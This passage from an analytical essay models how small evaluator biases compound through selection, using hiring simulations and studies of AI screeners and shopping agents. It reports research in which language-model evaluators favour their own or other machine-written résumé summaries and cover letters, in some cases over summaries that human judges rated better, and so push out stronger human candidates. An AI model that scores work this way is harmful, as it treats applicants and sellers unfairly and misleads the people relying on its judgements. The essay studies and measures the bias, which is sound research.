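| Top 20% | 6% | 12% | 18% |
| Top 5% | 5% | 14% | 24% |
| Top 1% | 4% | 15% | 30% |

The bias has a larger effect in harder contests because a bell curve thins out faster and faster toward its edge. A shift of 0.18 adds a small fraction to the number of listings above the bar when the bar is near the middle of the curve, and a large fraction when it is far out in the tail.

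A shortcut avoids the trial and error when d is small, because the relative advantage of machine-written listings is then roughly d times the winners' average score, which animal breeders call the selection intensity. That average is 0.80 when half the candidates win, 1.40 for the top 20%, 2.06 for the top 5% and 2.67 for the top 1%. With d at 0.18, the shortcut gives an advantage of 0.18 × 2.06, or 37%, for the top 5%, while the exact figure is 43%. The shortcut is nearly exact in easy contests but too low in very hard ones.

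Selection intensity rises slowly as fewer entries are chosen, which limits how much a single contest can shift the outcome. Choosing the top 1% instead of the top half makes the contest fifty times more selective but only about quadruples the relative advantage, from 14% to 59%. With b at 0.55, no realistic selection ratio turns a 10% minority into a majority in one contest.

The assumption of equal spread matters because sellers who all use the same few models may produce listings of more uniform quality than sellers who write their own, with fewer terrible listings and fewer superb ones. Suppose the scores of machine-written listings have a standard deviation 10% smaller than those of human-written listings, and b is still 0.55. Machine-written listings then make up 10% of the top 5%, so their advantage is gone, and about 8% of the top 1%, which is less than their starting share. If their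 spread is instead 10% wider, they make up 17% of the top 5%. A test that records only which of two versions wins can't distinguish these cases, so anyone forecasting a hard contest should also collect scores and compare their spread.

The outcome also depends on how scores are distributed near the top. Real scores often come as whole numbers from 1 to 10, and hundreds of listings may tie at 9. Whatever breaks the tie, such as price, age or position in the list, then determines which of them are chosen. The figures for the top 1% are therefore less reliable than those for the top 20%.

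An evaluator that chooses where to look can also magnify a bias within a single contest. *On the Magnification of Small Biases in Hiring* (Davies, Van Wesep and Waters, 2019) analyses a board that must spend effort to learn how good each candidate for chief executive is. The board does best by dividing its effort unevenly, which gives the candidates unequal chances. If it has even an infinitesimal bias toward one candidate, it will direct its effort to make that candidate's selection as likely as possible. An AI shopping agent that skims a hundred listings and opens five must also choose where to look, although nobody has shown that such agents behave like the board in the model. If they do, a test in which the evaluator reads both texts in full would underestimate the preference rate.

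### What a small gap does in hiring

*Bias in context* (Hardy, Tey and colleagues, 2022), a study of hiring discrimination, used a large-scale computer simulation to see how a small gender bias affects who gets hired. The same method applies directly to bias about machine authorship.

The simulation's starting values came from a meta-analysis of recent experiments that had varied both the gender and the qualifications of fictional candidates. *Bias in Context* reports that hiring managers rated women slightly lower than men, with d = −0.30, and that better qualifications raised ratings far more, with d = 1.61. The core of the bias calculation can be written as

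score = −0.30 × W + E,

where W is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man. E covers everything else that affects the score, from skill to the evaluator's mood, and has a standard deviation of 1 in both groups.

With equal numbers of men and women, a gap of 0.30 accounts for only 2.2% of the variance in scores. Yet if employers hire 5% of the applicants, the cut-off method from the marketplace gives an odds ratio of 0.52, so a woman's odds of being hired are about half a man's.

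The same formula shows how the selection ratio changes this outcome when the bias and the applicants, half of whom are women, stay the same. If employers hire half of all applicants, women get 44% of the jobs and the odds ratio is 0.62. If they hire one in five, women get 40%. At one in twenty women get 35%, and at one in a hundred they get 31%, with an odds ratio of 0.44.

The share of variance is therefore a poor guide to whether a bias matters. In the marketplace, whether a machine wrote a listing explains only about 0.3% of the variance in scores, because the gap is smaller and machine-written listings are a minority. Yet the bias gives those listings a 43% better chance of reaching the top 5%.

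Hardy and colleagues also found that features of the hiring process changed the size of the effect, but none removed it, even when the assessments were extremely valid. The remaining bias could also undermine recruitment drives that brought in more applicants from the disadvantaged group.

### AI screeners and machine-written résumés

Xu and colleagues ran the closest equivalent of this experiment for machine-made text. They took 2,245 résumés that job seekers had posted on LiveCareer, a résumé-building site, before language models were widely used. Nine models each wrote a new executive summary, the short paragraph at the top of a résumé, from the rest of the document. Each model then compared its own summary with the original, shown in random order, and picked the stronger candidate. Skills, jobs and education were identical in both versions, so the evaluator saw only the two summaries.

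The paper's main result is a "self-preference bias" of 67% to 82% for the larger models, after controlling for length, tone and other features of the writing. This bias is the difference between how often a model picks its own summary and how often it picks the human one. If the model picks its own with probability b, the bias is 2b − 1. GPT-4o's 82% therefore means it chose its own summary about 91% of the time, and the full range corresponds to a b of roughly 0.83 to 0.91. A version of the paper published in October 2025 gave a bias of 68% to 92%. Among the small models, Mistral-7B had a b of 0.64, LLaMA-3.2-3B had 0.56 and LLaMA-3.2-1B showed no preference for its own text.

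These rates are even higher than the ones Laurito and colleagues found for product descriptions. Calling this "self-preference" overstates the result, though, because a comparison with human text can't distinguish a model's preference for its own writing from a preference for machine writing in general. When models chose between two models' summaries, the pattern was much less regular. DeepSeek-V3 leaned toward its own summaries, but GPT-4o also preferred DeepSeek-V3's to its own. Relative to human judgements of quality, none of the three models in this part of the study showed a statistically significant preference for itself over the other models. This fits Żatuchin's finding that models mostly have similar preferences.

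Two further checks address whether the models chose machine-written summaries simply because they were better. In the first, Xu and colleagues paid 18 people to judge samples of the pairs without knowing who had written what. The models still consistently chose their own summaries when the annotators thought the human one was better. In the second, each model polished the applicant's own summary under instructions to add or remove nothing, which is probably closer to how most applicants use these tools. This reduced the preference but didn't eliminate it. The published coefficients imply that GPT-4o's b fell from 0.91 to about 0.74, and LLaMA-3.3-70B's from 0.89 to 0.84.

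They then simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations, with 30 runs in each. Each run entered five candidate profiles twice, once with the human summary and once with the evaluator's own. The evaluator (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 or LLaMA-3.3-70B) chose four of the ten. An unbiased evaluator would choose two of each kind on average. Averaged over the three evaluators, candidates with machine-written summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation. The advantage was largest in business jobs such as sales and accounting, and smallest in fields such as agriculture and automobile work.

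If those figures are ratios, machine-written summaries won between 2.2 and 2.5 of the four places. But the paper also uses "more likely" for differences in percentage points, and if it does so here, the summaries won between 2.6 and 3.5.

On the first reading, the bias in the shortlists is much smaller than the pairwise rates would predict. These three evaluators had a b of 0.86 to 0.91 in the paired test, which the conversion formula turns into a d of 1.5 to 1.9. A gap that large should have given machine-written summaries about 3.3 to 3.6 of the four places, but the shortlists imply a d of only about 0.2 to 0.5. On the second reading, d is between 0.6 and 1.8, which matches the paired test only in the occupations with the strongest bias. One plausible reason for the shortfall is that each pool contained five different people, some better suited than others, while each pair in the earlier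 test described one person twice.

Selecting four in ten candidates is also lenient. If the gap stayed the same but only one in twenty were selected, a 23% advantage would grow to about 57%, and a 60% advantage to about 175%. Any report of a shortlisting advantage should therefore include the selection ratio.

Xu and colleagues first told the evaluators to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text, which cut LLaMA-3.3-70B's bias from 79% to 30% but DeepSeek-V3's only from 72% to 60%. They also had each evaluator vote alongside two small models with little preference, which lowered the bias of all three evaluators to between 23% and 30%. This second remedy is less impressive than it looks, because adding two voters who flip coins would halve any bias an evaluator has, including its preference for the better candidate.

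### When the evaluator can see the rest of the application

Real screeners usually see more than a summary. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to a preference when other evidence is available. They took fifty real CVs for each of ten jobs, half a close match to the job description and half a moderate match. Eleven models each wrote a cover letter for every candidate, 5,500 letters in all. Nine of those models then scored the candidates from 1 to 10 on the CV alone, the letter alone, or both together. The researchers ran every combination four times, for a total of 414,000 evaluations.

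AI models wrote all the letters, so the audit measures preferences among AI writers and can't give a b for machine against human text. It is useful here because it compares conditions. When evaluators saw only the letter, the most favoured writer, Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored 0.45 points above the average writer for the same candidates. When they also saw the CV, the largest advantage was about three-quarters smaller, at 0.12 points, shared by Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini.

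Showing evaluators the CV reversed the result for one writer, GPT-4o-mini. Its letters had an advantage of 0.44 points on their own and a disadvantage of 0.05 points with the CV. The letters kept unusually close to the wording of the job advertisement, the feature that evaluators rewarded most when they saw only the letters. When evaluators also saw the CV, they rewarded similarity to it just as strongly.

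The evaluators still agreed about which candidates were strong, whether or not they saw the letters, with an average rank correlation of about 0.9. But their agreement about which model had written the best letter for a given candidate fell from 0.63 to 0.27. They were now distinguishing between candidates mostly by their CVs.

Pagan and colleagues then tested how much harm a mismatch in letter writers could do. Each evaluator ranked the fifty candidates by CV alone, and the top 25 counted as strong. All the strong candidates then received letters from one model, and all the weaker ones from another. In the worst pairing, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, wrote the strong candidates' letters and DeepSeek V3.2 wrote the weaker ones'. The mismatch pushed an extra 7.3% of the strong candidates, or 1.8 of the 25, out of the top half.

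Even when everyone used the same writer, adding letters moved an average of 8.2% of strong candidates below the line, about two of the 25. The worst mismatch between writers therefore roughly doubled this baseline noise. Individual evaluators could be worse. For some pairings, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek V3.2 each displaced up to 3.2 strong candidates beyond the baseline.

The arrangement exaggerates the harm in one respect, since in reality strong candidates don't all use the worst tool while weak ones all use a good one, but it is mild in another, because half the candidates passed. Pagan and colleagues argue that applicants who use no AI face a larger gap, so the displacement figures are almost certainly lower bounds. That seems likely given the results of Xu, Li and Jiang, but the audit included no human-written letters that could confirm it.

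### Why tests on identical items overstate the effect

In a matched pair, both texts describe the same item, so the choice depends only on the wording. In a real contest, a machine-written listing for a poor kettle can compete against a human-written listing for a good one, and the quality of the kettle may matter far more than the prose. The main error in forecasts of this kind is to take b from a matched test and use it in d = √2 × Φ⁻¹(b) as if the competing items were still identical.

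The same problem arises in experiments where each person takes part in both conditions. Lakens gives an example with two sets of ratings that average 7.7 and 8.7. By one common measure, the difference between them accounts for 26% of the variance if different people gave the two sets, and 71% if the same people gave both. The second figure is higher because the calculation removes the variation between individuals, so the same one-point difference accounts for a larger share of the variance that remains.

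The correction needs one more number. Let r be the correlation, across many items, between the score of an item's machine-written version and the score of its human-written version. If good kettles score well whoever describes them, r is close to 1. Lakens gives the standard deviation of the difference between two paired measurements as √(SD₁² + SD₂² − 2r × SD₁ × SD₂), which is √(2(1 − r)) when both standard deviations are 1. For a b from matched pairs, the conversion is therefore

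d = √(2(1 − r)) × Φ⁻¹(b).

When r is 0, this is the original formula, which was correct for the marketplace with a single kettle. As r approaches 1, the gap shrinks toward zero, however lopsided b is. An evaluator may pick the machine version in 90% of matched pairs because of a tiny score advantage that only matters when everything else is equal.

The audit of cover letters gives a rough idea of how large r can be. With the CV visible, Gemini 3.5 Flash's letters won 56% of comparisons with other writers' letters for the same candidate. The uncorrected formula turns 56% into a d of 0.21. But the actual advantage was 0.12 points, and the scores of all fifty candidates had a standard deviation of about 2 points, judging by the spreads and averages that Pagan and colleagues report for CVs alone. The true gap was therefore about 0.06 standard deviations, less than a third of the uncorrected figure.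 The two figures agree if r is about 0.9. This estimate is approximate, partly because ties count as half a win, which moves the win rate closer to 50%.

The table shows how much this changes the machine-written share of the top 5% when 10% of all entries are machine-written. The last column uses 0.78, the average preference rate for product descriptions in the experiment by Laurito and colleagues.

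| Correlation between versions (r) | b = 0.55 | b = 0.65 | b = 0.78 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (items identical) | 14% | 24% | 44% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 19% | 32% |
| 0.9 (roughly the cover-letter audit) | 11% | 14% | 18% |

Taken at face value, the product figure implies that machine-written listings would win 44% of the top places. If products differ as much as the job candidates did, and the evaluator can see the differences, machine-written listings would win 18%, which is still nearly double their starting share.

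Other audits confirm that substance can change scores considerably. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) reports that one model, MiniMax-M3, gave a résumé for a software job an average score of 72.0. The average fell to 59.5 when the researchers removed three required qualifications and rose to 81.2 when they added three preferred ones. The model's shortlisting recommendation stayed the same, so even a large change in score has no effect unless it moves the candidate across the cutoff. Presentation still mattered, since all four models in the audit picked the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second.

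A large r depends on the evaluator having good evidence and using it. If a shopping agent reads only the descriptions, a weak product with excellent copy may score as well as a strong one, and r will be low. The same applies to a screener that reads cover letters without CVs. Evaluators scored the letters higher than the CVs, and the average gap between strong and moderate candidates was 1.89 points on letters, compared with 2.25 on CVs. Pagan and colleagues attribute this to AI prose that presents every candidate favourably. If machine writing makes weak and strong work harder to tell apart, it lowers r and gives a preference about style more influence over what is chosen.

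More evidence does not reduce every evaluator's bias either. DeepSeek V3.2's rankings of the different letters for the same candidate became more lopsided once it could see the CV, while the rankings of five of the nine evaluators became clearly more even. Rankings within one candidate ignore how many points separate the letters, so this result doesn't contradict the smaller average gap. But it matters when the leading candidates are nearly tied. Two almost identical kettles competing for the last promoted place are in effect a matched pair, so the full b applies to them.

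The best test would vary substance and style separately, as *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) does. It builds candidate profiles at set levels of competence for real occupations, then presents each profile in several forms, including bullet points, paragraphs and AI-polished prose. With this kind of design, dividing the average score difference between polished and plain versions by the spread of scores across all the candidates gives the standardised gap directly, without conversion from b, provided that the mix of weak and strong candidates resembles the one in the real contest.

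In the marketplace, the 14% share of the top 5% applies if all the sellers offer the same kettle. If the kettles differ in quality and the evaluator weighs price, reviews and specifications as heavily as the AI screeners weighed CVs, the share is about 11%, and only slightly higher even in the top 1%.

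## Whether bias adds up across successive stages

A listing in the invented marketplace has to win more than one contest. The search ranking decides which kettles a shopping agent sees, a recommender puts forward some of those, and the agent buys one. Suppose listings meet in random pairs at each of these three stages, and one of each pair goes through. Pairs of the same kind leave the machine-written share unchanged, so only mixed pairs matter, and the machine-written listing wins 55% of those. If p is the share before a stage, the share after it is

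p + (2b − 1) × p × (1 − p).

With b at 0.55, the share rises from 10% to 10.9% after the search ranking, 11.9% after the recommendation and 12.9% after the purchase. These figures are again for sellers who all offer the same kettle. If the kettles differ as much as the job candidates did in the cover-letter audit by Pagan and colleagues, the machine-written listing wins about 51.6% of mixed pairs, and the share reaches only 10.9% after all three stages.

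### Fresh judgements and reused scores

The calculation assumes that the stages are biased in the same direction but that their other errors are independent. If the search ranking overrates a listing by chance, that doesn't make the recommender more likely to overrate it.

A platform could instead compute one score per listing and use it at every stage. If the later stages use the same pass mark, every listing that passed the first stage will pass them too, so they have no effect. If the remaining listings are compared with new rivals, the listing with the highest score in each group of eight wins, so the three stages are equivalent to a single best-of-eight contest.

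| Machine-written share after | Fresh judgement each time | Same score, new rivals | Same score, same pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search ranking | 10.9% | 10.9% | 10.9% |
| Recommendation | 11.9% | 11.7% | 10.9% |
| Purchase | 12.9% | 12.4% | 10.9% |

When later stages reuse the same score, the bias has less effect there because the surviving listings are no longer typical of their groups. Suppose the search ranking keeps the top half of all listings. Human-written listings have to reach the top half without the machine-written listings' advantage of 0.18 standard deviations, so those that do tend to be better in other respects. Among the survivors, machine-written listings score only about 0.07 higher on average. If a later evaluator judges the listings afresh, its score doesn't depend on those other qualities, so the full 0.18 applies again.

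The difference is small in this example because choosing one of two is not very selective. If each of the three stages kept only the top fifth, the machine-written share would rise to 19% with fresh judgements and to 15% with a reused score.

Stages can also be biased in opposite directions. If the search ranking picks the machine version 55% of the time and the recommender picks it 45% of the time, the share rises to 10.9% and then falls to 9.9%.

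### The simulated company

The best-known evidence that small biases accumulate comes from a simulation by Martell, Lane and Emrich (1996) in *Male-Female Differences*. The simulated company had eight levels, with 500 positions at the bottom and 10 at the top, and began with equal numbers of men and women. Ratings slightly favoured men, with sex explaining only 1% of the variance. In each cycle some employees left at random, and the highest-rated people on the level below replaced them. Once new employees had replaced all the original staff, men held 65% of the top positions.

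People often repeat this result in a form that makes the bias sound smaller than it was. *Why so Few, Still?*, a review of the obstacles facing women faculty of color, gives the 65% figure but describes the bias as "a 1% downgrade" to women's evaluations. On a scale with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, a 1% downgrade would be half a point, or a d of 0.05. One per cent of the variance is four times as much. For two groups of equal size, the conversion is

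d = 2r / √(1 − r²),

where r is the correlation between group and rating, and r² is the share of variance. With r² at 0.01, d is 0.20, which corresponds to a b of 0.556. The simulated managers were therefore about as biased as the marketplace's evaluator.

The 65% is also weaker evidence of accumulation than it appears. By the cut-off method, a single ranking that picked the 10 best-rated of the company's 1,425 people would already make the top level 64% male. Strong competition for a few places could therefore explain nearly the whole result, without bias compounding from one promotion to the next.

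In *Simulating Gender Stratification* (Robison-Cox, Martell and Emrich, 2007), two of the original researchers and a colleague varied the size of the company. The largest had seven levels and 27,531 managers, and the smallest had five levels and 757. Women generally kept a larger share of the upper levels in smaller companies, which the researchers attribute to fewer competitions on the way up and smaller pools of candidates. Because both change together, the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the number of stages from the effect of how difficult each one is.

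Even when bias explained 5% of the variance (a b of about 0.63), women's share of the upper levels stayed above the 17% that the simulation was meant to match. Bias had a much larger effect when combined with other obstacles. When the companies also divided careers into line and staff jobs, women made up only 5% of chief executives in the large company and 10% in the small one.

These simulations also differ from a product search because an employee who misses one promotion can compete again in the next cycle, while a listing that misses the first page of results gets no second chance at that sale. Women who were passed over accumulated on the bottom level until they made up more than half of it, so later promotions drew on a larger pool of women.

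### Penalties that add up in a running total

Du, Nordell and Joseph (2021), in *Insidious Nonetheless*, kept the eight levels but replaced the general bias with six specific kinds of unequal treatment. Employees work on projects that are equally likely to succeed or fail. A success adds about 10 points to an employee's total, and a failure subtracts about 10. Occasional "stretch" projects count three times as much. In each promotion cycle, a random 15% of employees at each level leave, and those with the highest totals move up.

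Women in the model get slightly less credit for successes and slightly more blame for failures, whether they work alone or in mixed teams. Some lose points for complaining about this treatment. Women also need 20% more successes than the average qualified man to get a stretch project. Gender explains 2.2% of the variance in the credit for a project, which works out at about 3% of the credit itself.

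Men and women each made up half of every level without these biases, but men dominated the upper levels when all six were present. Small penalties on nearly every project affected the company as a whole more than unequal access to stretch projects, which greatly changed a few careers. The women who reached the top had better records than the men beside them. Similarly, human-written listings that survive a biased ranking are better than they look.

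Such small penalties build up because they are added to a running total. On each project, a woman loses about 0.3 points relative to a man, while luck moves each total by about 10 points either way. After one project, the gap between the groups is about 0.03 standard deviations. After n projects, the penalties add up to 0.3n, but good and bad luck partly cancel, so the spread due to luck grows only with the square root of n. The gap becomes 0.03 × √n, or 0.3 standard deviations after 100 projects and 0.6 after 400, ignoring differences in the employees' starting totals. A seller's long-run rating could magnify a slight bias in the same way if it combined many separate judgements.

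But the employees in this model don't differ in ability. Every project is a coin toss, so only luck can obscure the effect of the bias, and luck averages out over many projects. If good employees instead succeeded 60% of the time and poor ones 40%, the difference between them would average 4 points per project, more than ten times the gender penalty, and it would add up just as steadily. The standardised gap between men and women would then level off instead of growing without limit. Du and colleagues acknowledge that real biases may be larger, smaller or less consistent than the ones they modelled.

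### What the 2024 replication found

Meldgin, Mitchell and Oswald (2024), in *Modeling Gender Differences in the Job Promotion Process*, rebuilt the 1996 simulation to find out what its result depends on. The men's advantage accumulated only under fairly restrictive conditions: decades of typical promotion cycles, a constant difference between men's and women's average ratings, equal variance within each group, and employees leaving at random at a low, constant rate.

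The shift takes decades because a company replaces its staff slowly. If 15% leave each year, as in the model by Du and colleagues, about 55 of the original 1,425 people will still be there after 20 years. A company whose ratings became biased last year would look almost unchanged, and one that changed its rating system every few years might never reach the simulation's final state.

Meldgin and colleagues then varied the conditions and found that the bias accumulated more when fewer people left. A likely reason is that fewer departures make each promotion harder to get, and a given bias has a larger effect in a harder contest. Filling all the vacancies above requires promoting about 28% of the bottom level when 15% of each level leaves, but only 9% when 5% leaves.

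Gender bias had less effect when departures depended more strongly on performance, good or poor. This may be for the same reason that a reused score does less harm than a fresh judgement. If poorly rated employees leave, the women who remain have already passed one biased test, so they are stronger than average in other respects. If highly rated employees leave for better jobs, a disproportionate number of them are men, which reduces men's advantage among the employees who remain.

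The replication also found that differences in variance can often matter more than differences in averages. Suppose men and women have the same average rating, but the standard deviation of men's ratings is 10% larger. By the cut-off method, men would then get 66% of the top 10 of 1,425 positions in a single ranking, slightly more than with the 1% bias. If the standard deviation were 20% larger, they would get 79%.

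Based on these results, Meldgin and colleagues suggest that developing talent and recognising high performers might do more for women at the top than programmes to reduce bias in evaluations. That is a plausible reading of the model, but a simulation can only show what a difference in variance would do if it existed. Companies would have to check their own ratings to find out whether they have one. The replication gives anyone applying the result elsewhere a set of conditions to check, which is more useful than a general warning that small biases accumulate, but it does not refute that claim.

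### The dispute over small effects

Psychologists have debated the same question about the Implicit Association Test, a timed sorting task that measures how readily people associate a social group with, for example, good or bad qualities. Two reviews had found that scores on the race version correlated with discriminatory behaviour at 0.148 and 0.236, explaining 2.2% and 5.6% of the variance. In *Statistically Small Effects of the Implicit Association Test Can Have Societally Large Effects* (Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek, 2015), the test's developers and a colleague argued that effects of this size matter if they apply to many people at once or to the same person repeatedly.

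Their example of the first kind concerns police stops in New York City. Using the lower correlation, they compared a force in which every officer scored one standard deviation below the average on the test with a force in which every officer scored one above. In the first force, the gap between stops of Black and White people would be smaller by 9,976 stops a year, or 5.7% of all stops.

That may be a serious harm, but the bias hasn't accumulated. The effect is large in absolute terms because the city is large. Likewise, an evaluator that picks the machine-written listing in 55% of a million choices is no more biased than one that picks it in 55% of a hundred. Scale makes the shift more certain and more consequential, but it doesn't increase the machine-written share of what gets chosen.

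The argument about repetition is different. Suppose members of one group get through an event unharmed 99% of the time and members of another 98% of the time. After k events, the fractions who have never come to harm differ by

0.99ᵏ − 0.98ᵏ.

If one group has a 1% chance of harm at each event and another has a 2% chance, the shares harmed at least once differ by 17.4 percentage points after 25 events, although the underlying correlation is only 0.041. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that one bad outcome counts against someone permanently, that the probabilities never change and that the events are independent. If the same people came to harm every time, the difference would still be one percentage point after 25 events.

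Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues (2015), in *Using the IAT to Predict Ethnic and Racial Discrimination*, replied that such thought experiments depend on "untested and arguably untenable assumptions". They also pointed out that the correlations came from controlled laboratory settings, where the test still explained at most a small fraction of the variance in behaviour. This is a strong objection to the police example, which applies a laboratory correlation to policing on the street and treats it as causal. It is a weaker objection to the formula, which shows what would follow if its assumptions held. Both sides had a stake, since Greenwald and Nosek were officers of a nonprofit that studies implicit bias, while Mitchell and Oswald had written the critical review and would later work on the replication of the company simulation.

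The dispute then widened to small effects in general. Götz, Gosling and Rentfrow (2022) argued in *Small Effects* that most real effects on complex behaviour will be small because it has many causes, and that small effects can have substantial consequences at scale and over time. Primbs, Pennington and colleagues (2023) replied in *Are Small Effects the Indispensable Foundation for a Cumulative Psychological Science?* that anyone who calls a small effect consequential should provide evidence, or at least a falsifiable argument. Anvari, Kievit and colleagues (2023) added in *Not All Effects Are Indispensable* that researchers should consider what might counteract an effect as well as what might amplify it.

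The critics have the better case on the burden of proof, because almost any effect "can accumulate". But Götz and colleagues are right that an effect shouldn't be dismissed just because it is small at one stage. The four-fifths rule, which US courts use to detect discrimination and which Greenwald and colleagues also discuss, shows why. Under this rule, a group that gets a favourable outcome less than 80% as often as another may have suffered adverse impact. The rule protects people, not product listings, but if it applied to the marketplace, each of the three stages would pass. A human-written listing survives the search ranking 91% as often as a machine-written one. With fresh judgements at every stage, it survives all three only 75% as often, so the process as a whole would fail.

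The marketplace could supply the evidence the critics ask for by recording the machine-written share after each stage. It would need about 900 final winners, and so about 7,200 listings at the start, to tell a final share of 12.9% from the original 10% with 80% power. The experiments on AI shoppers and recruiters covered earlier each measured a single decision, so they can supply a value for b but can't confirm that the bias adds up.

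### Which assumptions hold for AI evaluators

A constant bias is more plausible for a model than for a company's managers, who differ from one another and change jobs. If one model ranks every listing in a market, all sellers face the same bias, and it will probably last until the developer updates the model. But an update can change the bias without warning, and an authorship label can reverse it, as Haverals and Martin found with literary texts. A forecast can reasonably treat b as constant for the life of a model, but not for decades.

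A temporary change in the bias may not have a lasting effect either. In one experiment, Du and colleagues imposed a quota of 70% women on every level of a simulated company above the lowest, then removed it. The men's advantage returned as long as biased norms from outside the company still influenced the ratings. The company's make-up depended more on the current bias than on the company's past. An evaluator's preference for machine-made work might therefore also fade from the results once a developer corrected it, provided the supply of work had not changed in the meantime.

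It is harder to assume that successive judgements are independent when AI makes them. The AI screeners in the audit by Pagan and colleagues agreed closely about which candidates were strong. If shopping agents and search rankings agree as closely about kettles, their successive judgements will be more like reusing one score than making a fresh assessment each time, especially where one model runs every stage. Using different models might therefore make the bias add up faster, if they all favour machine-written text but otherwise disagree.

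The assumptions of random departures and equal variance also look doubtful. Sellers withdraw listings that don't sell, so departures from the marketplace are not random. In the simulated company, departures linked to performance weakened the bias, but the same may not hold in the marketplace, because an evaluator that decides what sells also influences which sellers give up. The equal-variance assumption may also fail if machine-written listings are more uniform than human-written ones.

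AI allows many more repetitions than a company's promotion cycles do, since sellers can revise their listings every week. This speed adds rounds, whose effect depends on carry-over, but it doesn't add stages within a round. A purchase that takes an agent two seconds still has only three stages. With b at 0.55, it would take about 23 stages to raise the machine-written share from 10% to half. Because each stage halves the field, that would require starting with more than eight million listings for every one sold.

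## When winners shape the next round's supply

Three stages of choosing raise the machine-written share in the invented marketplace from 10% to 12.9%, and the process ends there unless the winners affect what sellers write next. Suppose they do. Each week the evaluator compares listings in random pairs, and before the next week every seller replaces their listing with an imitation of a winner. An imitation of a machine-written listing is also machine-written, perhaps because the seller pastes the winner into a chatbot and asks for something similar.

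Each round then changes the machine-written share, p, by the same formula as one of those stages:

p′ = p + p(1 − p)(2b − 1).

Unlike a stage, though, a round refills the field, so the marketplace can go on indefinitely with the 10,000 listings it has.

The factor 2b − 1 is the *selection coefficient*, s, which measures the relative advantage of machine-made work per round. When b = 0.55, s is 0.1. This table shows the results of repeating the calculation round by round from a starting share of 10%.

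| Preference rate (b) | s | Share after 10 rounds | Round in which the share passes 50% | Round in which it passes 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.02 | 12% | 111 | 220 |
| 0.55 | 0.10 | 23% | 23 | 44 |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 43% | 12 | 22 |
| 0.65 | 0.30 | 66% | 8 | 15 |
| 0.78 | 0.56 | 98% | 5 | 8 |

A quick estimate for the 50% column is 2.2 divided by s. The odds of a machine-written listing start at one to nine and grow by a factor of about 1 + s each round, and 2.2 is the natural logarithm of 9. This gives 110, 22 and 11 rounds for the first three rows and about 4 for the last.

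Growth is slow while machine-written listings are rare. With b at 0.55, a marketplace that began with 1% machine-written listings would need about 25 rounds to reach 10%. The share rises fastest near 50%, by 2.5 percentage points a round, then slows as human-written listings run out.

These figures assume that all sellers offer the same kettle. If the kettles differ as much as the candidates in the cover-letter audit did, the machine-written listing wins about 51.6% of mixed pairs, and machine-written listings take about 70 rounds to become the majority. For sellers who rewrite every week, that is 16 months instead of five. The table also holds b constant and, less realistically, assumes that every listing in the next round imitates a winner.

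### Models retrained on chosen outputs

Winners can also shape the next round's supply when developers train new models on works that people selected. Midjourney, an image generator, offers four pictures for each prompt, and users enlarge the one they like. The JourneyDB dataset collects the enlarged pictures, so a model trained on it learns only from winners. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) worked out what happens if this loop repeats in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*.

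In their model, a user sees K candidates drawn from the current generator. Each candidate x has a reward r(x), a number for how appealing it is, and the user picks candidate k with probability

e^r(xₖ) / [e^r(x₁) + … + e^r(x_K)].

The next generator reproduces the chosen outputs exactly, so the share of each output changes by a factor H:

p′(x) = p(x) × H(x), where H(x) is the average of K × e^r(x) / [e^r(x) + the sum of e^r over K − 1 random rivals].

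The marketplace is the simplest case, with two options and two kinds of listing. A machine-written listing is paired with another machine-written listing with probability p, which gives a factor of 1, and otherwise with a human-written one, which gives 2b. H is then p + 2b(1 − p), and multiplying by p gives the share formula again. A preference rate of 0.55 corresponds to a reward gap of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. The original model does not compare human with machine work, since all its candidates come from a generator, but the algebra applies to any two kinds.

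As K, the number of options evaluators see, grows, H(x) approaches e^r(x) divided by its average over all outputs, so p′(x) becomes proportional to p(x)e^r(x). With a reward gap of 0.20, one round raises the machine-written share from 10% to 10.9% if evaluators see two options, 11.4% if they see four, and 12.0% in the limit. The share passes half in round 23 with two options, round 15 with four, and round 11 in the limit.

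Under this rule, adding options therefore increases the effect of a fixed advantage only up to a point, whereas with bell-curve scores the effect keeps growing as the contest gets harder. If the marketplace copied only the top 5% of listings by bell-curve score, the share would be close to half after six rounds. The two models differ because the K-option rule is equivalent to adding random noise that produces extreme scores more often than a bell curve does. In a large field, those lucky scores limit the effect of a fixed advantage.

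In the limiting case, an output's share after t rounds is proportional to its original share times e^(t × r(x)). Eleven rounds with a gap of 0.20 therefore have the same effect as one round with a gap of 2.2. Because e^2.2 is about 9, that is just enough to cancel the nine-to-one head start of the human-written listings. Ferbach and colleagues point out that the result matches reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training models toward what raters prefer. That method uses a penalty to keep the model close to its original behaviour, and t rounds of curation are equivalent to a penalty of 1/t.

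They also prove where the loop ends. The average of e^r rises in every round by at least

(K − 1)/K × (variance of e^r) / (highest value of e^r),

and it stops rising only when no variance remains. The generator converges to its original distribution restricted to the outputs with the highest reward. Those outputs keep their original proportions relative to one another, and the share of everything else goes to zero. The size of the reward gap affects how long this takes but has no effect on the end point.

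The theorem requires the highest-reward outputs to have some share at the start, so curation of this kind can't produce a style that nobody has written yet. It also implies that if sellers could copy everything that made a listing score well, the top-scoring listing would eventually take over, whatever the average difference between human-written and machine-written listings. That listing might be written by a person. With 10,000 listings, a 10% machine-written share and b at 0.55, the top-scoring listing is machine-written only about 18% of the time. The share formula in the marketplace calculation instead assumes that copies are written the same way as the original, by a person or a machine, but lose what made it exceptional. That seems reasonable for sellers who ask a chatbot for "something like this", but less so for sellers who copy a best-seller word for word.

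Ferbach and colleagues tested the loop on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as aeroplanes, cats and ships. At each of ten steps, a generator produced 50,000 images, a simulated user kept 2,500, and the generator trained on those. When the reward was based on the probability an image classifier assigned to an image showing an aeroplane, the generator eventually produced almost only aeroplanes. The preference in this run was strong, as an image with a probability of 1 earned a reward 5 points higher than one with a probability of 0, which corresponds to a b of 0.993.

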